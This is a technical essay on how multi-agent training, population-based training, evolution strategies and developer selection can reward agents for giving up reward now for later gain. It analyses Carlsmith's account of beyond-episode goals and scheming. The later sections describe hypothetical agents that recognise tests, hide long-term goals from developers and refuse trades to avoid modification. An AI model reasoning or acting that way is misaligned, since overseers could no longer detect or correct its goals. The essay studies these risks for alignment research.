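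For each pairing, Lu and colleagues reported results from the better of two training methods, and the choice of method sometimes changed the outcome. In their headline result against LOLA, an earlier shaping algorithm that looks one learning step ahead, M-FOS scored −0.73 and LOLA scored −2.09. With the method that produced the −0.51, M-FOS and LOLA scored about the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found a flaw in how such agents assign credit. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. A move in one of these games affects the rest of that game, but it also affects the co-player's update, and through it every later game in all $B$ series. The correct credit for the move is therefore

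$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(R^{\,b}_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}\Big),$$

where $R^{\,b}_{\text{now}}$ is the reward still to come in the current game and $R^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later games in series $b'$. Each move has only a small influence on the co-player's update, but that influence reaches every series. A rule that follows only the agent's own series gives the current game too much weight and can lose sight of the benefit of shaping.

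With the corrected rule, their agents kept defection low early in the trial and exploited the naive co-player towards the end. This fits an incentive that stops with the trial, because a co-player's willingness to cooperate has no further value once no games remain. Agents trained with M-FOS's rule in the same setting defected from the start and earned less. (Lu and colleagues had calculated each game's expected result exactly for much simpler policies, which may explain why the rule worked for them.)

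Language models can also learn to shape. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained pairs of two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models on trials of five games with 20 rounds each. In the baseline, both models updated after every game on that game's reward. In the other condition, one model updated only at the end of the trial, on the reward from all five games. The table gives the average reward per round after training. The payoffs differ from those of Lu and colleagues.

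| Game | Each player, both with per-game credit | Shaper with trial credit | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt stag together, but hare is the safe choice. Nine in ten baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare, while runs with a shaper consistently settled on stag, so shaping helped both players here.

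The shaper differed from the baseline both in its credit rule and in seeing a summary of earlier play. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one baseline model a summary of the current game and found that the extra information alone didn't produce shaping. A closer control would have given the baseline a summary of the whole trial while keeping per-game credit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the co-player kept cooperating for 0.10 a round, although two defectors earn 1.00 each and its own updates counted only the current game. This was probably because the shaper first made cooperation more rewarding and then slowly withdrew the benefit. By then the co-player almost always cooperated, so it had few chances to discover that defecting earned more. In the game of gifts, the average push away from giving was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of giving. The push is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01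 at $p = 0.99$, so a nearly certain habit fades slowly even when every update still opposes it on average. Someone who saw only the finished co-player might instead suspect that it was accepting losses for some later purpose.

Shaping doesn't always require credit from later games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on single games of 100 rounds, assigning credit only within each game. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Because an agent didn't know whom it faced, it learned to work out the co-player's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made it open to shaping within the same game, and agents trained on this mixture came to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were playing, or removed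 the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

Training that credits a move only with reward from the same game can still teach an agent to give up reward in round 10, if doing so changes the co-player's behaviour by round 30 and the agent gains from the change before the game ends. The same agent might later play a series of games against a co-player that learns only between them, and accept a loss in the first game to influence how the co-player plays the second. Its training would not have credited that loss with the later gain, but the habit of giving up reward early to influence a co-player could carry over from single games.

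## Selection between learners, and learning from correlations

An agent can learn to give up reward for later gain even if every update ignores later reward. Training often includes a step that compares whole learners and keeps the better ones, and a learner's score can depend on its earlier actions even if no update credited them. Some update rules can also credit the current action for reward that an earlier action caused, because successive actions are correlated. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated both problems in 2020.

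### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With a cross-episode discount of $g$, cooperating changes the credited return by $-0.5 + g$, which is positive only if $g$ is greater than 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount to 0, so the agent should have learned to defect.

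The agent receives no input and can't see its last action. Its policy is a single number that fixes its probability $p$ of cooperating. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, the average push towards cooperating is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p),$$

which is the push from the game of gifts with a sacrifice of 0.5 instead of 1. As expected, agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always learned to defect.

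Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and compares them at intervals of $T$ steps. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights and settings such as the learning rate, and then varies the settings slightly. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. The updates within each learner still ignored later reward, but many populations now cooperated. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

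Selection acts more often when intervals are short, and large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for it to copy. The distribution of the random starting policies implies that the most cooperative of 10 learners typically starts with $p$ at about 0.82, and the most cooperative of 1,000 at about 0.96. When cooperation is nearly certain, the updates reduce it slowly, as with the shaped co-player, so selection has time to copy such a learner.

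The effect also appears outside reinforcement learning. In a second test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next error. A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent on its current error didn't make such predictions, but population-based training often produced learners that did.

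### Why copying favours cooperation

Krueger and colleagues proposed two causes. One is that selection covers a longer period than a single update. If a learner cooperates throughout an interval, its early cooperation raises rewards that arrive before the next comparison. To test this cause alone, they replaced the copying with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to adjust the policy for the total reward of the last $T$ steps. Leaving aside what an interval inherits from the one before, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation changes that total by

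$$-\tfrac{1}{2}T + (T-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}T - 1.$$

This is −0.5 at $T = 1$ and 4 at $T = 10$. Their agents cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

But population-based training produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, when it compares learners after every step. The proposed cause here is a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it is more likely to have inherited a good situation. Selection compares rewards that include the inheritance. If a learner's $p$ stays the same from one step to the next, its average reward is

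$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1),$$

which rises with $p$. The update inside the learner subtracts the inherited part on average, for the reason that made the lucky days in the game of gifts cancel out, but a comparison between learners does not.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The agents don't learn individually, but after every step the worst-performing agent becomes a copy of the best. Each agent keeps its own environment, so a copy starts in the situation left by the agent it replaced.

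| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 0.5 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 copies agent 1 |
| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, 0.5 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 copies agent 2 (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 copies a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | agent 1 copies a cooperator (no change) |
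| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 copies a cooperator |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | agent 2 copies a cooperator (no change) |

Their account covers the first two steps and concludes that the cycle repeats. If the rule is applied literally, it removes both defectors within a few more steps, which supports their point more strongly. Defecting spreads only while defectors can still use up earlier cooperation, and after that they lose to the cooperators. In the full experiment, the updates inside each learner would keep producing new defectors.

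The effect of the interval $T$ depends on how the copying works. In Krueger and colleagues' version, halving $T$ doubles the number of learners replaced over the same amount of training. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a version in which each network is replaced with probability $\tau$ after every interval of length $\tau$. Shorter intervals then make comparisons more frequent without changing the expected number of replacements. An experimenter could use this version to test whether short intervals produce cooperation by themselves or only because they increase copying.

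### Why some Q-learners cooperate

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer loop and no credit for later reward. This learner averages the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. On 10% of steps it picks at random, so it takes the one with the lower average about 5% of the time.

If the agent had cooperated in the previous episode half the time, regardless of its current action, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5, so it would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself tends to defect after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0. It therefore compares −0.5 for defecting with 0 for cooperating.

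In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues had given it a start that favoured cooperation, by planting a memory of defecting after a defection, with a reward of −0.5, and setting the initial situation as if the agent had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

The favourable start makes cooperating look better at first. When the agent defects at random, it earns 0.5, which lifts the average for defecting to 0, and before long defecting looks better. The agent switches to defecting, but only the first defection in a run earns 0.5, and each further one earns −0.5. The average for defecting is still based on few trials, so these losses quickly pull it below the average for cooperating, and the agent switches back.

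Sustained cooperation depends on this switching back and forth. An agent that settled on cooperating, apart from its random choices, would estimate −0.05 for cooperating and 0.45 for defecting, and would promptly defect. In the runs that stayed cooperative, both estimates stayed near −0.07. If both actions average −0.07, so does the agent's overall reward, and setting $(p-1)/2$ to −0.07 gives a cooperation rate $p$ of 86%, which is within the observed range. In the other runs, the agents settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Calculating the estimates as for the agent that settled on cooperating gives −0.45 and −0.95.

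A more general result helps explain why the cooperating agents never settled. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 finding by Bell and colleagues that, in environments whose rewards depend directly on the agent's policy, agents that learn action values can converge only to *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if no other action looks better to an agent that follows it. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable in Krueger and colleagues' game, because defecting looks better by 0.5 to an agent that always cooperates.

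In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, the economists Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe a closely related effect, *spontaneous coupling*, between two learners in a prisoner's dilemma. While both learners cooperate, each finds by experimenting that defecting earns more reward. Once one switches, the other soon follows, and both learn that defecting against a defector earns little. They rarely try cooperating while both defect, so their estimates of its value stay high, and they drift back to it. The cycle depends on estimates of rarely used actions changing slowly. When an algorithm updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed, including those it didn't take, the learners stop cooperating.

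It is less certain whether such cooperation lasts. It persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended their runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but they didn't prove that it would continue indefinitely. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two Q-learners in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They proved that only mutual defection is stable in the long run if both learners keep exploring, but learners that give later reward a high weight can take extremely long to reach it. They also cite simulations in which cooperation couldn't last when learners gave later reward a small weight.

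Krueger and colleagues' agents cooperated even though they gave later reward no weight, which seems surprising given these simulations. But they played against their own past actions rather than another learner. They also averaged over all past rewards, so each new reward changed their estimates less than the one before, whereas Xu and Zhao's learners give new rewards a constant weight. Running the agents for fifty thousand steps may therefore be a weaker test of whether their cooperation lasts than it appears.

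### Rotating learners among environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ uses copy $(i + t) \bmod N$ at step $t$, so it changes copies after every action. A cooperator still gives up 0.5, but the next learner to use that copy collects the benefit of 1. Selection then favours the recipient over the cooperator. When there are more learners than steps between comparisons, no learner uses the same copy twice in that interval.

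Swapping also breaks the correlation that misleads Q-learning. Each learner now inherits a situation determined by another learner's action, so cooperators and defectors should inherit good situations about equally often, and defecting looks better by 0.5. With swapping, none of the Q-learners came to cooperate most of the time.

With population-based training, swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of plain REINFORCE, except in some small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and $T = 1$, cooperation remained as high as 20%. Chance may explain some of this, because a few rounds of copying can make all ten learners nearly identical, and selection can't remove cooperation if there is no defector to copy.

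Context swapping did not work in their simulation of news recommendation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article makes users of that type more interested in its topic, and users who see articles they like return more often. Each recommender learns to predict clicks, so it can raise its accuracy by changing its users.

Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, over 20 trials. Selection on accuracy every ten steps made the recommenders learn faster, but users' interests also changed more, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated. At the same accuracy, selected recommenders changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly capable recommenders can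 exploit the incentive.

Adding context swapping to population-based training made no significant difference to these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The authors believe context swapping doesn't suit this environment because the copies start with the same users and then drift apart, so the best recommendations may differ from copy to copy. A learner that moves between copies at every step is therefore trying to learn several tasks. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the copies can differ only in whether the last action was to cooperate or defect, and the best myopic action is the same in both cases.

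The recommender is also weaker evidence of reward sacrifice than the prisoner's dilemma. Its users changed even without selection, because every recommendation in the simulation affects them. A recommendation can also change a user without being any less accurate. Demonstrating a sacrifice would require finding recommendations that lowered accuracy at the time and raised it later.

### Evolving language models

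Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) have since applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight learners in parallel, each a copy of a small Qwen model, on logic puzzles, on mathematics and other questions, and on simulated office and household apps. At intervals, they tested each learner on validation tasks kept out of its training. If a learner was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best learner by a set margin, they changed its settings at random, a step they call mutation. If it trailed by more, it also received a stronger learner's weights.

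The table gives average accuracy on the logic puzzles near the end of training, from carefully tuned initial settings and from deliberately poor ones.

| Training | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent learners | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying with mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Copying alone prevented most of the damage from poor settings. In another test, on a mixture of mathematics, science and programming questions, Xu and colleagues trained new, independent learners with the settings that the population had ended with. These learners did better than learners with the original settings but worse than the population, so selection had improved the models through both the weights it copied and the settings it found.

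This doesn't mean that the training rewarded sacrifices across episodes. In Krueger and colleagues' game, a learner's previous action determines the situation in which it earns its next score. Here, solving or failing a training puzzle doesn't change the validation puzzles, and can affect later results only through the model's weights. A model could in principle give more varied answers in training, get fewer of them right, and learn more from the results. The ordinary updates would penalise the wrong answers, while selection would favour the model if it later did better on the validation test. Carlsmith describes the same possibility with 1,000 imaginary *StarCraft* players. Each plays 100 games, learning as it goes, and the designers keep whichever does best in the last game. Any player that could lose early games in a way that improved its last one would have an advantage.

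This pressure was probably slight in Xu and colleagues' experiments. On the logic puzzles, each learner took a validation test about every 0.4 hours during 66 hours of training, and most results led to no copying, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma with $T = 1$, selection replaced a fifth of the population after every action. The pressure would be greater if a population trained and took its tests among the same users, or in a workspace that was never reset, because each learner would then face the effects of its own earlier behaviour.

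*Evolution strategies*, a family of methods that apply small random changes to a model's weights and keep what helps, do without credit for individual actions altogether. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to train language models with up to eight billion weights. At each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the weights of copy $n$, and measured its reward. They then moved the original weights $\theta$ towards the noise that had worked well:

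$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $Z_n$ is copy $n$'s reward relative to the average, in standard deviations.

A discount inside the update can't make this method myopic, because the update applies a copy's whole score to everything the copy did and doesn't credit each action separately. If every copy played Krueger and colleagues' game for many steps in its own environment, its average reward would be close to $(p-1)/2$, and the method would favour cooperation. The method would favour defection if each copy instead played one step from a situation that its own weights hadn't influenced. A designer who wants to remove the incentive therefore has to do it through the environment and the score.

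Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with standard reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A three-billion-weight Qwen model solved 60.5% of the puzzles after training with evolution strategies and 32.5% after the best reinforcement learning run. Each puzzle takes a single response and has no effect on the next, so the model could not give up reward in one episode to gain more in another.

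### Selection by developers

Developers also act as an outer loop when they compare saved versions of a model, try different settings or abandon one training method for another. Xu and colleagues tuned their initial settings by hand over successive trial runs, as is common. Carlsmith calls this kind of selection "grad student descent". He accepts that it could in principle favour longer-term goals, but expects it to be weak compared with gradient descent and ignores it when he estimates how likely scheming is.

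The arithmetic supports his view for a single round of selection. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate models holds back part of an answer so that users return tomorrow, and this habit makes a model twice as likely to pass the company's test. Then only about 2% of the models that pass have the habit. But if the company builds each new set of candidates from those that passed, and they inherit the habit, the odds double each time, and after seven rounds the share is about 56%. This assumes nothing else changes the odds. If the updates between rounds penalise holding back enough to halve the odds each time, the two effects cancel and the habit stays rare.

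*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses similar arithmetic to distinguish selection from training. In its example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce aligned models, 90% of aligned models pass a certain test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. If the developer trains each model separately and discards any that fail, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, the chance would probably stay at about 10%, according to the post, because a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

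Discarding finished models can make a habit of sacrificing reward for later episodes more common, but only if some candidate already has the habit. Gradient descent can build it up step by step if the updates credit it. Population-based training falls between the two, because the copied learners keep training and selection then acts on the results.

The post acknowledges that the distinction is less sharp in practice, because developers use the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. One commenter adds that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case selecting among them would make little difference. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, objects to treating training and validation measures as separate kinds, since an ordinary training objective already contains many imperfect measures of alignment. A similar overlap could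 exist for return visits if users tend to give higher ratings to responses that also bring them back. Training on the ratings would then already favour some of what a company later selects for.

The strength of the pressure from developers therefore depends on what they measure and how often they build on the winning model. If they choose a model by its score on separate puzzles, one that sacrifices reward in one puzzle for the next has no advantage. It can have an advantage if they choose by return visits, or by third-episode results as in the ORBIT comparison.

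## Why a rewarded sacrifice does not reveal the agent's goal

If training rewards an agent for giving up reward now and collecting more later, that explains why the agent does so, but not what it is trying to achieve. Several quite different motives would lead it to make the same sacrifice during training, and some of them would make it behave very differently after training.

### Four explanations of one gift

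The game of gifts can be played in trials of five days. The agent can see which day it is, and the updates credit each choice with all the reward still to come in the trial. A reset at the end of each trial removes any waiting gift. After plenty of training, the agent gives on day 2, which reduces its reward by 1 that day and increases it by 10 on day 3.

The agent may be pursuing the total reward of the trial, which is the quantity the updates were based on. If so, it gives because it expects to get the gift back before day 5 ends.

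The agent may also be acting from habit. Giving on days 1 to 4 always raised the return, so the updates could have produced a tendency to give on those days without considering day 3. Carlsmith thinks that a model's motives may start as a mix of rules of thumb and competing impulses, with no clear goal behind them. He also points out that a model can care whether its answer is honest without caring what the answer leads to. An agent might likewise value giving without caring about its effects.

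Or the agent may want reward only within its current episode but be wrong about when that episode ends. If it believes the trial lasts a month, it has just as much reason to give on day 2, and its mistake makes no difference until day 5.

Such mistakes could arise because a model may not measure time in hours. Carlsmith suggests that simulated steps, words or clicks might be more natural units. Suppose training allows an AI office assistant 100 clicks per task, which take a few minutes. If the assistant later works for someone who replies once a day, 100 clicks might last for months. If it still plans 100 clicks ahead, it gives weight to consequences far later than any that affected its updates, though its goal hasn't changed. Carlsmith counts this as a reason to expect goals that outlast the episode, because he defines an episode in calendar time. It can therefore be hard, even in principle,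 to distinguish a mistake about where the episode ends from a longer-term goal.

Finally, the agent may have a beyond-episode goal, such as getting as much total reward as possible over all time. The gift on day 2 adds to that total too.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent, since Carlsmith expects real models to have mixed motives. In some set-ups, the agent didn't choose the loss. In First-Explore, for example, the designers decided how many episodes to spend exploring.

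### Goals that earn the same reward

Even if training rewarded the sacrifice, the agent may still have a beyond-episode goal. An agent that wants reward only in this trial gives on days 1 to 4 and takes on day 5. It earns nothing on day 1, 10 on each of the next three days and 11 on the last, for a total of 41. An agent that wants reward for ever, and knows about the reset, does the same, because a gift left on day 5 would disappear. Since the two agents behave identically and earn the same rewards, the reward-based updates don't favour either goal.

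Without the reset, the second agent would also give on day 5, for the sake of the next trial. This lowers the credited return by 1, so the updates discourage it. But they could teach the agent to make an exception on the last day without changing its goal. The goal might also survive because the pressure against it is weak. Giving gains 9 on each of the first four days and loses only 1 on the fifth, and Carlsmith notes that training has some "slack", meaning it can leave in place a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum.

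*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a general way of predicting an AI system's motives from its training. It asks which patterns of thinking would, through the behaviour they cause in training, get themselves selected and so still influence the system after release. It gives three main candidates:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward.
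- *Schemers* want power in the long run and treat selection as a means to it.
- *Kludges* pursue a collection of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user.

If there is a single best way to behave in training, the most successful versions of all three kinds of agent behave that way. After release, they behave differently. A schemer may try to disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. In the game of gifts, an agent that only has a habit of giving on the first four days would probably do nothing unusual if its owners put it in charge of a year-long project, but an agent that wants reward forever might look for ways to secure its supply.

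The post also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which could be the main source of an AI system's motives. It says motives will probably keep changing after release, especially if systems gain better memory and continue learning. Even a complete record of what training rewarded would therefore leave some doubt about what the agent wants.

### How much one sacrifice should change the estimate

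How far a sacrifice supports a beyond-episode goal depends on how much more likely it is with such a goal than without one. Let $P$ be the probability of the sacrifice if the agent has the goal, $Q$ the probability if it doesn't, and $p$ the probability of the goal before anyone saw the sacrifice. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the goal afterwards is

$$\frac{pP}{pP + (1-p)Q}.$$

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. They start from a 10% probability that the agent has a beyond-episode goal.

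| What training did | Chance of sacrifice with the goal | Chance without the goal | Probability of the goal after a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded the sacrifice | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Gave no credit for the later gain | 60% | 2% | 77% |
| 5% chance that it gave credit unnoticed | 62% | 7% | 51% |
| 20% chance that it gave credit unnoticed | 67% | 21% | 27% |

In the first row, any agent that has learned the task will probably make the sacrifice, so seeing it leaves the probability that the agent has the goal at 10%, as would seeing ten more of the same kind. In the second row, the sacrifice is 30 times as likely if the agent has the goal (60%) as if it doesn't (2%). The chance with the goal is only 60% because some agents with long-term goals would have learned not to act on them. The 2% is the chance that an agent without the goal makes the sacrifice anyway, because of random exploration,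 habits or mistakes about the episode boundary.

The last two rows average the first two, weighted by the chance of unnoticed credit. If that chance is 5%, the probability of a sacrifice without the goal is 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 7%, which lowers the final probability from 77% to 51%. The possibility of a missing reset or a one-line error in the credit calculation could easily justify a 5% chance.

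The result depends just as much on the 2% probability of a sacrifice without any longer goal. If earlier training had taught the agent to share, that probability might be 20%. The second row's result would then be 25%, even though the experimenter was right that the latest training gave no credit.

Training may also affect the 10% starting probability. Carlsmith thinks that deliberately training a model to pursue long-term goals makes beyond-episode goals more likely, whether the training uses long episodes or short episodes whose rewards encourage long-term planning. A trial of several episodes counts as a long episode here. If training on trials raised the starting probability to 20%, a rewarded sacrifice would leave it at 20%. A sacrifice that training rewarded is therefore poor evidence of a longer-term goal, but learning that it was rewarded doesn't make that goal less likely.

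### How a goal could outgrow the episode

Carlsmith argues that beyond-episode goals might arise without direct pressure, partly because goals have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that learns to solve the mathematics problems it receives may simply want them solved. Allowing five minutes for each problem in training doesn't imply that the model stops caring after five minutes.

Carlsmith describes three ways such a goal could arise. They differ in when the model comes to understand that it is a model in training and how that training works (*situational awareness*).

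In the first case, the coin-collecting model develops its goal before it understands its situation. It comes to want coins over all time, perhaps because it doesn't know that other episodes exist. Once it understands its situation, it realises that it will get more coins in the end if it scores well and avoids modification.

In the second, the model already understands its training when the goal forms. Carlsmith's example is an AI scientist whose goals keep developing until it wants to understand as much of the universe as it can. It then concludes that high reward now will help it do so later. Reflection could have a similar effect on a model with a loose set of coin-related impulses, which might try to make sense of them and decide that it really wants as many coins as possible, for ever. Carlsmith compares this with people who adopt very long-term goals after studying ethics, but he doesn't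 rely on the comparison much, since many people never reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

In the third case, training extends the goal's time horizon. A model might understand its training but be curious only about the present episode, and lose some reward by pursuing that curiosity. If its curiosity extended far enough into the future, the model would have a reason to earn full reward now so that it could satisfy its curiosity later, so an update towards longer-term curiosity would raise the reward.

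This third route is difficult because gradient descent, the method behind most of these updates, changes a model in tiny steps and follows only those that help immediately. Making the curiosity last slightly longer might not help, for instance if the model still couldn't hope to escape modification within that time. Carlsmith compares it to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into a person devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small steps can't achieve have misled people before, for example about the evolution of the eye. The steps would also be easier if a small part of the model already had a long-term goal and pursued reward because of it, since training could then gradually give that part more influence.

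Training penalizes a model for sacrificing reward within the incentivized episode, which works against goals that extend beyond that episode. Carlsmith's mathematics model might spend its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, because it judges this more likely to succeed than trying to solve it now, but it would get no reward for the letter. Designers can apply the same pressure deliberately by offering a model coins later in exchange for coins now and penalizing it in training if it accepts.

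When training credits a whole trial, this protection covers only sacrifices whose gains come after the trial, because training penalises only those. In the game of gifts, it applies to a gift on day 5 but not to one on day 2. The agent therefore gets practice at accepting losses for later gains within the trial.

### Whether rewards within an episode can favour longer goals

Carlsmith also says that, by definition, the updates do not directly pressure a model to have beyond-episode goals. In a reply on LessWrong, a reader objects that no definition can establish this. The definition identifies which consequences can affect the updates, but the updates may favour goals about other consequences too.

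In the reader's clearest example, researchers have excellent tools for examining a model's internal workings and use them to reward the model, during the episode, for any internal sign that it cares about what happens after time $t$. No consequence after $t$ would influence the updates, yet the researchers would be training the model to care about those consequences. It would be misleading at best to say that their training does not directly push the model that way. The reader proposes the name "incentivizing episode" instead, because the episode does the incentivizing and we can't tell in advance which goals it will favour.

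Carlsmith accepts that a long-term goal may sometimes earn more reward than a short-term one, for instance because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for collecting coins. He also imagines a company that wants a model to care about long-term profit and rewards it today for decisions that seem likely to bring such profit. If the company judges well enough, the model might earn the most reward by really aiming at long-term profit. Carlsmith agrees that in these cases it is natural to say training directly pressures the model toward the long-term goal. He still calls the goals beyond-episode, because the profits themselves arrive too late to affect any update.

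The remaining disagreement is largely about how much the word "directly" matters. The reader thinks it matters little, by analogy with how anyone who keeps a number $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two they set out to control. On this view, what matters is how reliably the longer goal goes with high reward in the episode. But controlling one of these numbers always controls the other, whereas a model may have to choose between collecting coins now and collecting them over all time. If such choices occur in training, the updates push against the longer goal. If they never occur, the updates may strengthen both goals equally, which isn't a reason to expect the longer one in particular. The reader accepts that training on such choices might overcome the pressure, and is unsure how often training would favour a beyond-episode goal over one that stops at the boundary.

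An experimenter can use Carlsmith's definition to identify which later events could have changed an update, but not to identify which goals the updates encouraged.

A common way for rewards within an episode to favour longer goals is through forecasts. Suppose that the game of gifts credits each choice only with reward received the same day, but a rater adds to that reward by estimating how much tomorrow's agent will receive. If the agent gives, the rater puts the probability of a gift at $h$, and if it takes, at $m$. Giving then changes today's reward by

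$$-1 + 10\,(h - m).$$

A rater who can't tell what the agent did has $h = m$, and the updates favour taking. With $h = 0.7$ and $m = 0.3$, the gain from giving is 3. With a perfect rater, $h = 1$ and $m = 0$, so the gain is 9, the same as if training waited for tomorrow's reward and credited it in full. Carlsmith notes that perfect forecasts would produce the same updates as the real outcomes, and that this is one way to train a model to plan far ahead in short episodes. The incentivized episode is still one day long here, because forecasts don't count towards it.

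This agent received reward on the same day, based on the forecast, but an observer who saw only the units taken and given would think it had sacrificed reward. The agent may have learned to care about tomorrow's reward, or only about what the rater believes. Pursuing either goal earns the most reward as long as the rater is right.

The claim that an agent acquired a long-term goal on its own can be misleading because it has two possible meanings. It may mean only that the updates used no reward from after the incentivized episode, which the experimenter can confirm from the training record. It may also mean that training did nothing to encourage the goal, in which case the experimenter also has to check whether raters rewarded plans for the distant future, or whether designers kept the models that seemed most far-sighted.

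### Agents that never make the sacrifice

We can't tell whether an agent has a long-term goal from whether it makes a sacrifice that training rewards. An agent that never makes the sacrifice has probably failed to learn the task, like the RL² agents that turned on the spot in Norman and Clune's mazes, and that failure reveals little about its goals.

An agent with a long-term goal can still earn full reward when training gives no credit for the later gain. It may never have had a chance to give up reward in one episode for more in another. It may also want something that the test doesn't offer. Carlsmith's AI scientist, for example, might see no point in giving up reward today for more tomorrow if reward doesn't help it understand the universe.

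An agent that understands its training has a further reason to refuse to give up reward now, because the updates may then change its goal and its developers may notice. Carlsmith therefore expects that a model that wants coins over all time might refuse to give up coins now for more later, because it expects to collect far more if its goal survives training. That refusal would look the same as one from a model that cares only about coins in the present episode.

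Suppose, using the invented numbers from the second row of the table, that an agent with a beyond-episode goal sacrifices reward 60% of the time, and one without it 2% of the time. A single test without a sacrifice then lowers the probability of the goal from 10% to about 4%, and ten independent tests without one lower it to about 1 in 70,000. But if half of the agents with such a goal recognise every test and always refuse to sacrifice reward, ten tests without a sacrifice lower the probability only to about 6%, because the tests can rule out only the agents that don't hide their goal.

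Training against sacrifices can make the agent's goal even harder to identify. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, a post on LessWrong, warns that training may raise a model's scores on alignment tests without changing its motives. Penalising every sacrifice might remove the long-term goal, or it might only teach the agent not to act on that goal where the developer can see.

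For this reason, developers learn more from the same test if they run it early. Before a model understands that it is in training, it has no strategic reason to refuse the trade, so a refusal is better evidence that it doesn't value the later coins. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about removing long-term goals at this stage, although he doubts that the training will always be thorough or varied enough.

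## Finding out what the training rewarded

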